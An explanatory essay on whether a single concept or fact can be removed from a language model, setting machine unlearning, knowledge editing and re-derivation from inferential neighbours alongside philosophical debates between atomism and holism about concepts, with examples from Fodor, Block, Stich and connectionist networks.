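# Can One Concept Be Removed from an AI Model Without Its Inferential Neighbors?

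## What removing a concept would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns a great deal about the world from training on a vast amount of writing, and the people responsible for it sometimes want to remove part of that knowledge. Someone may demand that a company erase their personal details, a publisher may object that the model can recite a novel, or a developer may fear that it could help a user make a weapon. People who want such removals assume that a model can lose one piece of knowledge and keep the rest.

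Removing a piece of knowledge is difficult because it has inferential neighbors, the facts and concepts that it follows from or that follow from it. Suppose someone wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model has also learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the tower is in the French capital, and that the French president lives in Paris. If the model keeps these facts and can reason at all, it may infer again that Paris is the capital. Removing them too would erase much more than the one fact they wanted forgotten.

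### A fact, a concept and an ability

The request about Paris concerns a fact. A fact can be stated in a sentence, and its parts are concepts: PARIS, FRANCE and CAPITAL, in the capital letters philosophers use for concepts. In *Concepts*, Shea (2024) reserves the word "concept" for a mental representation that refers to something in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others. Shea calls the information a thinker has about that thing a "conception", and gives "Paris is the capital of France" as an example. So a model might lose the fact but keep the concept PARIS, and still use it to answer questions about the Louvre and the Seine. Similarly, on the account Shea reports, someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in the muscles has a false belief about arthritis rather than a different concept. Theories of concepts disagree about whether PARIS would remain entirely unchanged after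 the fact was lost.

An ability is different from a fact. Planning a rail tour of Europe's capitals draws on the fact that Paris is the capital of France, on many other facts, and on skills such as reading a timetable. A model that had lost only the fact about Paris could still plan the rest of the tour. Some philosophers identify concepts themselves with abilities. *Concepts* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on this view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The entry describes the view that concepts are representations as the default in cognitive science.

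Engineers sometimes use the word "concept" differently. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), and define a concept as an entity together with every triplet that contains it. Removing the concept of Paris in this sense means stopping the model from naming Paris when a user describes the city, and from describing the city when a user names it. Shea would call that removing a conception. Yamashita and colleagues leave procedural knowledge (how to do something) for later work.

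### Why there is no entry to delete

A model's knowledge lies in its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts little by little so that the model predicts its training text better. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a trained model that, after processing "The dog barked at the", may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". Similarly, the weights make "Paris" a very likely continuation of "The capital of France is", and that high probability is all an outside observer sees of the fact.

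One can point to the ones and zeros that make up an ordinary computer file. Lemley and Cooper stress that this is generally impossible with a model. Even the people who build and train models usually do not know exactly what a model has retained or where, so AI companies are not hiding the answer. Some researchers are trying to avoid this problem by building language models that hold facts in a separate, editable store outside the weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) belongs to this line of work. One could delete the line about the French capital from such a store, but most language models have no such line.

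### Unlearning, editing and filtering

That leaves three routes. The first is unlearning: changing a trained model so that it no longer has the chosen knowledge. Methods under this name typically train the model a little more, so that the unwanted answer becomes improbable, or so that the model replies "I don't know", or so that its internal activity becomes noise whenever the topic comes up. Knowledge editing also changes a trained model, but puts a new fact in the place of the old one, so that (France, capital, Paris) becomes, say, (France, capital, Lyon). An edit of this kind has ripple effects, which are the further changes that it logically requires: if Lyon is the capital and the Eiffel Tower has not moved, then the Eiffel Tower no longer stands in the capital. (Some papers use "ripple effects" for unwanted side effects too.)

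In data filtering, the developer leaves the chosen material out of the training data, so the model never directly learns it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this has a great advantage, because documents that were absent from training cannot have affected the weights. If the model already exists, though, the developer has to retrain it from scratch. Filtering also works only on discrete pieces of data, and a fact that appears throughout a language is hardly discrete. To filter out the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a developer would have to find every sentence that states it and decide what to do about news reports in which "Paris" means the French government.

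A strict definition of unlearning uses filtering, or training without the unwanted data, as its standard. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call the training data $D$, the part to remove the forget set $F$, and the rest, $D \setminus F$, the retain set. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if the altered model comes from the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions is below some tolerance $\tau$. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that meet this definition and to call the rest suppression, editing or refusal.

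Their proposal would make papers easier to compare, but it addresses a different question from the one about Paris. If a thousand documents in $D \setminus F$ mention the French capital, the retrained model will name it, and so should a model that has correctly unlearned $F$. The strict definition concerns the influence of documents. Someone who wants to remove the fact, whatever its source, needs the broader definition that most of the literature uses, in which the forget set contains the examples the model should lose and the retain set contains those it should keep.

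In that wider sense, the retain set is much larger than the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, observe that the forget set is finite while the retain set is "everything else" the model knows, which nobody can write down. Researchers therefore test a sample of the retain set and count any loss there as collateral damage. It can also be unclear which set a fact belongs to. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The original request doesn't settle this, so somebody has to decide. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that the choice of forget set determines both what a model can unlearn and what else it loses.

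### Three tests of success

The easiest test is whether the model still states the item that was meant to be removed. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model passes by declining to answer, saying it doesn't know or naming another city. A model with a filter that blocks the word "Paris" in its output would also pass, without any change to its weights. Yoon and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for measuring little else.

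A harder test is whether the model can recall the item under any prompting. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it usually reproduces it in at least one context that closely resembles the original source, such as the text of an encyclopedia article up to the missing name. It knows the fact only if it usually answers every question about it correctly, in different wordings and in both directions ("What is the capital of France?" and "Of which country is Paris the capital?"). Poor performance on one question is therefore enough to show that a model does not know a fact, but we can conclude that the fact has left the weights only if the model fails in every context, including the most helpful ones.

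Peleg and colleagues apply a similar standard, counting a fact as forgotten only if none of their questions elicits it. They use direct and reversed questions, as well as indirect ones that leave out the name of the topic. For Paris, an indirect question might ask for the capital of the country where the Loire flows. Researchers can also test for knowledge without relying on the answers a model gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by how reliably a right answer scores above the wrong ones. Some of its scores come from the model's internal activity, and in some cases these ranked a right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

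The third test is whether the model can work out the removed item from what it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A model has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Given the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's, which holds in the paper's invented families, the removed fact follows from the two retained ones. Those two are its supporting facts, and recovering the removed item from them is re-derivation. For Paris, two supporting facts would be that the Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and that it stands in the capital of France.

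Wu and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts in the model, $U$ the facts that a method has removed, and $R$ a set of rules of inference. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything the rules derive from them in any number of steps. A method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if $k$ is not in that closure. Because the closure includes the remaining facts, deep unlearning requires removing $k$ itself. If a method removes $k$ but leaves facts that imply it, Wu and colleagues call the result superficial unlearning. Their definition depends on the chosen rules, which suits family trees well. But much of what people infer in ordinary life is only probable, and a model could guess the capital of France from the number of embassies in Paris without any rule that guarantees the answer.

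### Identity, storage and derivation

Arguments about removal often conflate three questions that have separate answers. The identity question is what makes a representation the concept PARIS rather than some other concept. The storage question is which weights hold the knowledge about Paris, and whether they also hold anything else. The derivation question is what other information would let one infer that Paris is the capital of France.

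Concepts can depend on each other for their identity without being stored together, and they can be stored together without depending on each other. A printed dictionary has a separate entry for each word, although its definitions depend on one another. A recording of two buskers playing unrelated tunes on the same corner mixes the tunes so that neither can be cut out of the tape with scissors. A language model might resemble either. Researchers call the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share internal structure in a model their entanglement. Even a single fact may not be stored in just one place. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), different weights support the same fact in different tasks. If removing PARIS from a model also damaged its knowledge of Belgium, that would be evidence of entanglement, but it would not by itself show that the concept BELGIUM depends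 on the concept PARIS.

The problem of derivation is also independent of how a model stores facts. If the facts are in an external store, deleting the line about the French capital removes the stored fact completely, but the model can still infer it from the two lines about the Eiffel Tower.

Being able to derive a concept from its neighbors doesn't show that its links to them make it the concept it is, although a concept with so many inferential links can seem to consist of them. A philosopher who thinks that PARIS owes its identity to none of its links can still agree that one can infer the capital from the Eiffel Tower. *Meaning Holism* (2014), another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, describes a parallel case. Many philosophers have held that experience confirms or refutes statements only in groups. To conclude from this that the meanings of statements also depend on one another, one needs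 a further premise, for instance that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it.

All three questions become practical when the knowledge is dangerous. A developer may want a model to lose whatever would help someone build a weapon but keep the science that students and doctors use. If the two share weights, removal will damage the science. If the dangerous part follows from ordinary textbook facts, the model can pass the third test only by losing some of those facts. There may also be no definite thing to remove. Bogen and colleagues class "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" with the general patterns that a model learns across many documents, which no one can pick out of the training data. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a ban on help with bomb-making should cover only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Removing too little or too much does little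 harm when the fact is about Paris, but here removing too little leaves the model dangerous and removing too much makes it a poor chemistry tutor.

Philosophers have given three main answers to the question of identity. *Meaning Holism* sets them out for the meanings of words, but they also apply to concepts. Atomists hold that what makes something a given concept does not depend on its links to other concepts. Holists hold that it depends on its links to all other concepts. Molecularists hold that it depends only on its links to a small set of them, just as the meaning of "kill" may depend on "cause" and "die" but not on "Paris".

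## The atomist case: a concept stands on its own

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher and the best-known defender of atomism about concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, his version, which he called informational atomism, holds that the concept behind a single word is an unstructured "atom" that gets its content from certain relations to things in the environment. On this view, DOG does not contain ANIMAL or BARKS as parts, and a thinker could have DOG without having either.

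Fodor made much of his case with Ernest Lepore, another philosopher of language. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), they argue that some other fact about the word "dog" must explain why it means dog and not proton. Philosophers have looked for that explanation in the word's relation to things in the world or in its role in the language, which is mostly the inferences that speakers draw with it. If the role determines the meaning, a language without words for cats and animals might have no word for dogs either. But a language could have a word for dogs and no other words if the relation to the world determines the meaning. According to the philosopher Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Fodor accepted a similar claim about minds, insisting that there could be "punctate" minds, which have only one belief.

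### Dogs, foxes and the concept DOG

The relation Fodor had in mind is causal. A photograph of a woman called Judy may look just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to introduce the theory, whose modern form goes back to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Similarly, DOG means dog because dogs cause people to think DOG. A vet and a toddler believe very different things about dogs, but both have the concept because dogs cause both of them to think DOG.

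Beliefs may still help trigger the concept. The vet might recognize a rare breed by the shape of its skull, while the toddler knows only that dogs bark. An atomist can say that such knowledge helps connect a thinker to dogs but isn't part of what DOG means, and that different knowledge would work as well.

But things other than dogs also cause DOG. A fox at dusk can do it, and so can a dose of LSD or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" Seeing the fox and thinking DOG should count as a mistake. But if a concept means whatever causes it, then DOG means dog-or-fox and the thought was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A causal theory has to solve it without assuming what DOG means, because meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain.

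One proposal is that only the causes at work during learning determine what a concept means. A teacher corrects the child until only dogs set off DOG, and if a fox sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox at dusk on the last day of lessons would also have set off DOG, so we might as well say that the child has learned DOG-OR-FOX. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about dogs would explain one meaning by another. Another proposal is to count only the causes that operate in good light and at close range, which excludes the fox but doesn't answer the question about Fido.

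Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later refined, is asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause DOG only because people mistake them for dogs and dogs cause DOG. Dogs, on the other hand, don't need any help from foxes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, slightly adapted here, a representation $R$ means $X$ if:

1. It is a law that $X$s cause $R$.
2. Whenever something else, $Y$, also causes $R$, it does so only because $X$s do. Without the link from $X$s to $R$ there would be no link from $Y$s to $R$, but the link from $X$s does not depend on the link from $Y$s in this way.
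3. This dependence holds at a single moment, whatever the order in which the links arose.

In the fox example, if dogs no longer caused DOG, a fox that looked like a dog would not cause it either, because looking like a dog would no longer have that effect. If someone instead learned to tell foxes from dogs in any light, foxes would stop causing DOG but dogs would still cause it. So DOG means dog, and anyone who thinks DOG on seeing a fox is mistaken. The same reasoning applies to the question about Fido and to pictures. A discussion of Fodor in the Gifford Lectures gives the example that if cats didn't make people say "cat", pictures of cats wouldn't either.

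The condition that the dependence hold at a single moment excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so before, yet salivation doesn't mean food. This dependence lies in the past, because once a dog has learned the response, the bell could keep making it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

None of these conditions mentions what the thinker infers from DOG.

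### People who disagree need shared concepts

Suppose the meaning of a word depended on all the inferences its speaker draws with it. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block, 1993) defends theories of this general kind but clearly states the problem with them. One hiker infers "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake", and another does not. The two hikers then mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". So "Rattling snakes are dangerous" has a different meaning for the hiker who accepts it than for the one who rejects it, and they don't disagree.

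*Meaning Holism* lists further problems of this sort. People could not change their minds, since someone who went from "Dogs are good pets" to "Dogs are not good pets" would no longer mean the same thing by "dog" and "pet". They also could not validly draw a new conclusion, because its words would mean something different from the same words in the premises. A child could not learn any part of a language before mastering all of it. Two speakers could understand each other only if they shared every belief, and then neither would have anything to tell the other.

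Psychology would also lose useful generalizations. For example, thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink from it. This generalization is useful only if many people can have that belief, and if the belief depended on all their other beliefs, probably no two people would share it. Finally, most people find it obvious that they can learn there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo without changing what they mean by "elephant".

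Atomists avoid these problems. Both hikers have SNAKE because snakes cause it in both of them, so they can disagree about snakes. But holists have replies, such as that people can communicate if their meanings are merely similar. Fodor and Lepore admit that a convinced opponent might simply accept the strange consequences. And a molecularist, who ties a concept to only a few others, can let most beliefs vary without any change of meaning. Fodor and Lepore therefore wanted an argument that didn't depend on how much strangeness people would put up with.

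### The pet fish

They found one in the way words combine. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on the way grammar puts them together. In the notation of Pelletier, in *Holism and Compositionality*, $\mu$ gives the meaning of an expression, and there is some function $f$ such that

$$\mu(\text{pet fish}) = f(\mu(\text{pet}),\ \mu(\text{fish}),\ \mu(\text{rule})),$$

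where the rule is the grammatical one that joins the two words. Fodor and Lepore regard compositionality as non-negotiable. It explains how people can understand an unlimited number of sentences that they have never met before. It also explains why any language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can express the thought that Mary loves John.

The inference from "It's a pet fish" to "It weighs less than three ounces" is usually safe. But the conclusion doesn't follow from "It's a pet", since Great Danes are pets, or from "It's a fish", since tuna are fish. Pooling everything that follows from each doesn't yield it either. So the inferential role of "pet fish" is not a function of the inferential roles of "pet" and "fish". Since the meaning of "pet fish" is a function of the meanings of "pet" and "fish", meaning can't be inferential role.

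Fodor and Lepore use the example of someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous to show that replacing inferences with probabilities doesn't help. A world could contain very many cows and very many brown things, nearly all harmless, and a handful of brown cows, nearly all dangerous. In that world, a cow is unlikely to be dangerous, and so is a brown thing, but a brown cow is very likely to be.

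An atomist can easily explain the concept PET FISH. PET means pets, FISH means fish, and PET FISH means things that are both. Pet fish are usually light because they have to fit in a tank, but for the atomist their weight isn't part of the concept.

Defenders of the inferential theory can respond by counting only some inferences toward meaning, such as the one from "pet fish" to "fish", and leaving out the one about weight. But this requires a principled distinction between what is true by meaning alone and what also depends on the facts, and W. V. Quine had persuaded many philosophers that there is none. Fodor and Lepore conclude that one cannot consistently hold that meaning is inferential role, that language is compositional, and that Quine was right. They decline to say whether to give up the inferential theory or Quine's view, which may be why their title contains the word "probably".

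Block thinks the argument fails. If a holist counts every inference, then the role of "pet" already includes "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". Combined with "fish", that gives the conclusion about weight, so the roles compose. Anyone who leaves the conditional out of the role of "pet" has assumed that some inferences don't count, and so has assumed that holism is false. Block's own example is "snake", whose role includes "dangerous if rattling". Block answers the point about probabilities in the same way. On the theory that Fodor and Lepore attack, the meaning of "This snake is dangerous" is its probability given every other sentence, including its probability given that the snake rattles.

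In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore considered a position like this, that every inference holds by virtue of meaning, and called it "perfectly mad". Block lists half a dozen similar phrases from the book and finds hardly any argument to support them.

Block seems to be right about the argument as Fodor and Lepore stated it. But he concedes that a holistic theory doesn't by itself explain how people represent the meanings of words and use them to build the meanings of sentences, and that only such an explanation would account for our ability to understand new sentences. Someone who hears "pet fish" for the first time understands it at once, without having learned a clause about the weight of fish as part of "pet". Pelletier makes the related point that a mere function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole can add material that was in none of the parts. Defenders of compositionality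 want the meanings of the parts to explain the meaning of the whole.

If this is what compositionality requires, the pet fish example still supports atomism. But the philosopher McCullagh objects that Fodor and Lepore presuppose an "atomistic" form of compositionality. Under a weaker, "finitistic" form, the entailment from "is a brown cow" to "is dangerous" could be one of the starting points from which the other meanings are composed.

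According to *Meaning Holism*, semantic theories that tie the word "dog" to the set of dogs have so far been noticeably more productive than theories that tie it to a set of inferences. This is some evidence for atomism, though perhaps not much, because, as Block notes, linguists who study how meanings combine can largely ignore what gives each word its meaning.

### Hard cases for the atomist

Asymmetric dependence has not settled the disjunction problem. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa pointed out that an electrode in the right place could trigger DOG in someone's brain whether or not dogs could. This link doesn't depend on the one from dogs, so DOG fails Fodor's test, and nearly every other concept would fail for the same reason. The account may also be circular. The natural explanation of why foxes cause DOG only because dogs do is that DOG means dog and foxes look like dogs. But this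 explanation assumes the meaning that Fodor is trying to explain.

Robert Rupert answered the disjunction problem in 1999 with a different causal theory, which ignores imaginary cases and counts only what has happened in a thinker's life. On this theory, a concept means the natural kind that sets it off most reliably. Suppose a representation appears in four of six encounters with stoats, all three with weasels and one of four with ferrets. It means weasel, even though stoats have set it off more often. Foxes set off DOG only at dusk or at a distance, so they set it off unreliably, and electrodes don't matter because hardly anyone has had one. But some children have heard the question "What animal goes oink, oink?" more often than they have met a pig, and their concept PIG might turn out to mean the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this case and finds no generally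 accepted solution to the disjunction problem.

Words such as "unless" raise a different difficulty. A dog can make someone think DOG without help from other concepts, but nothing in the environment triggers the concept UNLESS. *Meaning Holism* also mentions "big", "of" and "quickly". Defenders of causal theories usually reply that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for meaning, so logical and mathematical concepts can get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from their inferential role. This is reasonable, but it leaves atomists with two theories of meaning, one of them borrowed from their opponents, while a holist can explain every word the same way. The concession matters less for removal, because hardly anyone wants a model to lose UNLESS. The requests concern people, books, substances and organisms, all of which can cause things.

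An older objection comes from Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, yet a person can deny without contradiction that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, so the two names seem to differ in meaning. Fodor later answered that the names correspond to two mental symbols with the same content. If so, removing all thought of Venus from a thinker would require removing both symbols.

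All these thinkers can encounter dogs, whereas a language model trained only on text is exposed only to the word "dog". People write the word partly because there are dogs, so a causal chain links dogs to the model's concept DOG, but it isn't clear that the chain is of the right kind. Fodor himself discussed the problem that if dogs could cause DOG by only one route, such as a single visual pattern, his conditions would imply that DOG means the pattern and not the animal. The single-route assumption is unrealistic for people, who see, hear and smell dogs, but it is more realistic for a model trained only on text. An atomist might therefore have to say that the model's DOG represents a word.

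### What atomism implies for removal

If atomism is right, a mind or a model can lose DOG without any change in what CAT, ANIMAL and PET mean, because each concept has its own link to the world. It is therefore coherent to ask for one concept to be removed and the others left unchanged. PARIS also stays the same concept when a model loses the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

Even if atomism is true, removing DOG would also remove some of its inferential neighbors. Nobody can believe that dogs are animals without DOG, because the concept is part of the belief. Compound concepts such as GUIDE DOG would disappear too. The thinker would keep the concept ANIMAL but lose some beliefs about animals.

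A concept may also depend on others for its connection to the world. If the toddler recognizes dogs only by their bark, losing BARK could break the connection between DOG and dogs, and the toddler would then lose DOG too. An atomist would say this dependence is an accident of how one toddler recognizes dogs and has nothing to do with what DOG means. The toddler would lose DOG whether or not the atomist is right, so this kind of damage does not refute atomism.

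Atomism also doesn't prevent re-derivation, and Fodor's own view of reasoning suggests that it would be common. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception works in modules that can use only a little of what a person knows. For example, the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains, Fodor denied that the systems that settle our beliefs are modular. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) wrote that the higher a cognitive process is, "the more it turns on the integration of information across superficially dissimilar domains". He compared such thinking to scientific discovery, where almost anything one knows may be relevant.

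So a thinker who has lost only the fact about the French capital could often work it out again. The stability that atomists value makes this easier, because the remaining beliefs keep their meanings. A lost concept is harder to recover. If DOG is an atom, it can't be built from other concepts, so nobody could recover it by reasoning alone. But a thinker without DOG could still work out that there is a barking animal that people keep as a pet and use to herd sheep, and for most purposes that description would work just as well.

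## The holist case: a concept is its place in a web

Holists hold that DOG is the concept it is because of its links to ANIMAL, BARK and PET, which have further links of their own, and so on through everything the thinker believes. So they think no mind could contain DOG and no other concept, though an atomist can imagine one that does. If holists are right, nobody can remove one concept from a mind or a model and leave the others exactly as they were.

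### From evidence to inference

According to *Meaning Holism*, philosophers often trace the view to Quine, who wrote in 1951 that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Suppose a chemist expects a liquid to boil at 80°C, and it boils at 85°C. She may give up her theory about the liquid, or she may blame the thermometer, the purity of the sample or the air pressure. The result counts against these assumptions together but doesn't show which one is false. But this point about evidence supports holism about meaning only if meaning is a method of verification, which few philosophers still believe.

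Block describes another argument for holism, based on how people learn science. A physics student can't learn "force" from a definition in words she already knows, because there is no such definition. She learns "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" together, by solving problems with them. The philosopher David Lewis therefore proposed defining a scientific term by its role in a whole theory.

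Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, applied a similar idea to words in general, holding that a word's meaning is its role in inference. Inference soon links a word to many others. From "squirrel" one can infer "animal", which is linked to "koala", which is linked to "Australia". One can also infer that a squirrel is not a building, so "squirrel" is linked to "building" as well.

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's approach, counts the inferences that speakers should make rather than those they do make. Someone who calls a ring gold is committed to its having a certain atomic number, even if she has never heard of atomic numbers. This keeps meanings fairly stable, because people's actual inferences about gold vary much more than the correct ones. But if every correct inference counted, the meaning of "gold" would still change when gold became more expensive than platinum, because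 speakers should then stop inferring that it costs less. Brandom also lets a whole community determine which inferences count. A model that lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France could then still use "Paris" with its usual meaning, provided that the model counts as a member of the community.

Block argues from psychology that functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, quickly leads to holism. Suppose one person says "darn" when in pain and another says "damn". The difference can matter, since someone might have a policy of using the milder word. A functional theory of the whole mind would therefore have to treat their pains as different states, and then also their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires, so that two people who differed only in how they swear would have no mental state in common.

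Block applies holism only to narrow content, the part of a thought's content that two people must share if they are exactly alike inside. In his example, twins grow up in different places, and "grug" means beer in one place and whiskey in the other. At ten, neither twin knows enough for this difference to affect them, so their thoughts about grug have the same narrow content. By twelve, each has learned which drink it is, and Block argues that the narrow contents now differ. If so, ordinary information changed them, and removing such information should change them too.

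### The argument in three steps

*Meaning Holism* finds the same argument behind most of these theories:

1. At least some of the inferences people draw with a word help make up what it means.
2. If any of these inferences do, they all do.
3. So every inference people draw with a word helps make up what it means.

Atomists deny the first step. Fodor holds that DOG means dog because of what causes it, and that none of the inferences from it contribute to its meaning. Molecularists accept the first step but deny the second. They would say the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is part of the word's meaning, while the inference to "dislikes commitment" is not.

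Holists can support the first step by pointing out that someone might draw an inference with "the Morning Star" but refuse to draw it with "the Evening Star", which would explain why the two names seem to differ in meaning. The second step rests on Quine's attack on the idea that some sentences are true by meaning alone. If no principle separates "unmarried" from "dislikes commitment", it looks arbitrary to count only the first as part of the meaning of "bachelor".

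Block is sympathetic to holism, but he rejects this defense of the second step. There is no principled line between men who are bald and men who aren't, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Quine's attack may also harm holism as much as it harms molecularism. If an inference can belong to a word's meaning only by being true in virtue of meaning, and nothing is true in virtue of meaning, then no inference belongs to any word's meaning. Block avoids this conclusion by saying that narrow contents are neither true nor false, so an inference can help constitute a narrow content without being true in virtue of it.

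Some holists argue indirectly, by trying to refute both atomism and molecularism. *Meaning Holism* points out that even if this succeeded, it would show only that the things that determine the meanings of our words are all connected, not that every change in them changes a meaning. The winner of an election depends on all the votes, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner. Similarly, PARIS might depend on everything a model knows about the city and still survive the loss of one fact.

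### Mrs. T

*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of a 1983 book by the philosopher Stephen Stich, describes a case in which a belief loses nearly all its neighbors. Mrs. T worked for Stich's family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as who had won a Senate race or where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot what a president does and who George Washington was.

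A few weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether an assassinated person dies. She no longer remembered what dying is and couldn't say whether she had died herself. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she again answered that he was assassinated.

Stich, who says he has idealized the case somewhat, asked people whether Mrs. T still believed at that point that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all said no. He uses their answer against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, identified by how it would interact with other sentences. Mrs. T's sentence would still have interacted with others in the same way. If someone had restored her other memories, she would have concluded at once that McKinley was dead, so the theory implies she still had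 the belief. Stich concludes that what a person believes also depends on the other beliefs she actually has.

The case is good evidence that a belief can't survive the loss of all its neighbors. It is weaker evidence for strict holism, which implies that the belief changed a little when she forgot where she had left her knitting. Few people would say that it did, or that it disappeared when she forgot George Washington. It seems to have disappeared when she forgot what killing and death are, as a molecularist would expect. An atomist can also agree that she had lost ASSASSINATION, because she could no longer recognize an assassination, which broke the link between assassinations and her concept. In the same way, the toddler who recognizes dogs only by their bark loses DOG along with BARK.

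Stich's less extreme cases suggest that sameness of belief comes in degrees. His eight-year-old son and a physicist both say that $E = mc^2$, but Stich is strongly inclined to say that their beliefs are radically different. He also imagines future scientists who have a very different theory of hydrogen but say, as we do, that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When he asked people whether this is the same belief as ours, most of them thought the answer was "yes and no".

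Mrs. T also shows why it isn't enough to test whether someone can state a fact. A tester who asked only what happened to McKinley would have concluded that her knowledge of the event was intact.

### Henry and the car keys

Removal requires the opposite of what happened to Mrs. T, with the belief deleted and its neighbors left intact. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that our everyday understanding of the mind assumes this is possible. Under this assumption, which they call propositional modularity, each belief is a separate state with its own meaning that can cause other beliefs and actions, so people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, we easily understand the claim that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

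Ramsey and colleagues concede that a belief may need a large background of other beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about cars, keys or refrigerators could not come to believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But they claim that once the background is there, a single belief can be gained or lost. When Henry learns where the keys are, he may or may not conclude that they aren't in his jacket. He may even keep searching the bedroom.

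Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks they need to concede more. In her version, if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he must also forget that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These are different beliefs, so she doubts that anyone can lose exactly one. But Henry loses only beliefs that depend on the forgotten one, and he could still remember what a phone is.

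Propositional modularity also implies that we can ask which belief led someone to a conclusion. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume that one of these three possibilities is true.

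Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it contains. To remove the proposition that cats have paws, a programmer could delete its node and links. The concepts CAT and PAW would remain, as would every other proposition about cats.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then built a memory of a different kind. Their Network A is a connectionist model, which means that it consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weights. Language models are vastly larger networks of the same general family. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. It learned to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. Each proposition enters the network as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and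 eight for the property:

| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |

Each hidden unit multiplies each signal it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called a bias. The output unit does the same with the signals from the hidden units. Training adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

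No part of the trained network stores the proposition that dogs have fur. "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each switch on eight input units, six of which they share, and all the signals then pass through the same four hidden units. Changing the weights to alter the answer about dogs could therefore easily alter the answer about cats. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask of the network, as we do of Clouseau, whether it used a particular proposition to reach an answer.

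They trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new proposition would add one node. Network B differs from Network A in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new proposition. A network trained on a few more or fewer propositions would differ from both. All of these networks would represent the fact that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues think they would share nothing that a connectionist theory could use to define that belief.

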